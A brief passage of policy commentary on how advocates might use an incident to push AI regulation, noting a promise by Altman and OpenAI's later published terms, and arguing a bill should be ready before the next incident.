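An advocate who had dealt with the companies would have had more to propose in September, but would have been disappointed if they were still relying on the companies' goodwill in November, when OpenAI published its terms. The attack made Altman's promise possible within two months, but the promise had shrunk about two months later. Advocates who want to use the next incident may need to have a bill ready before it happens.
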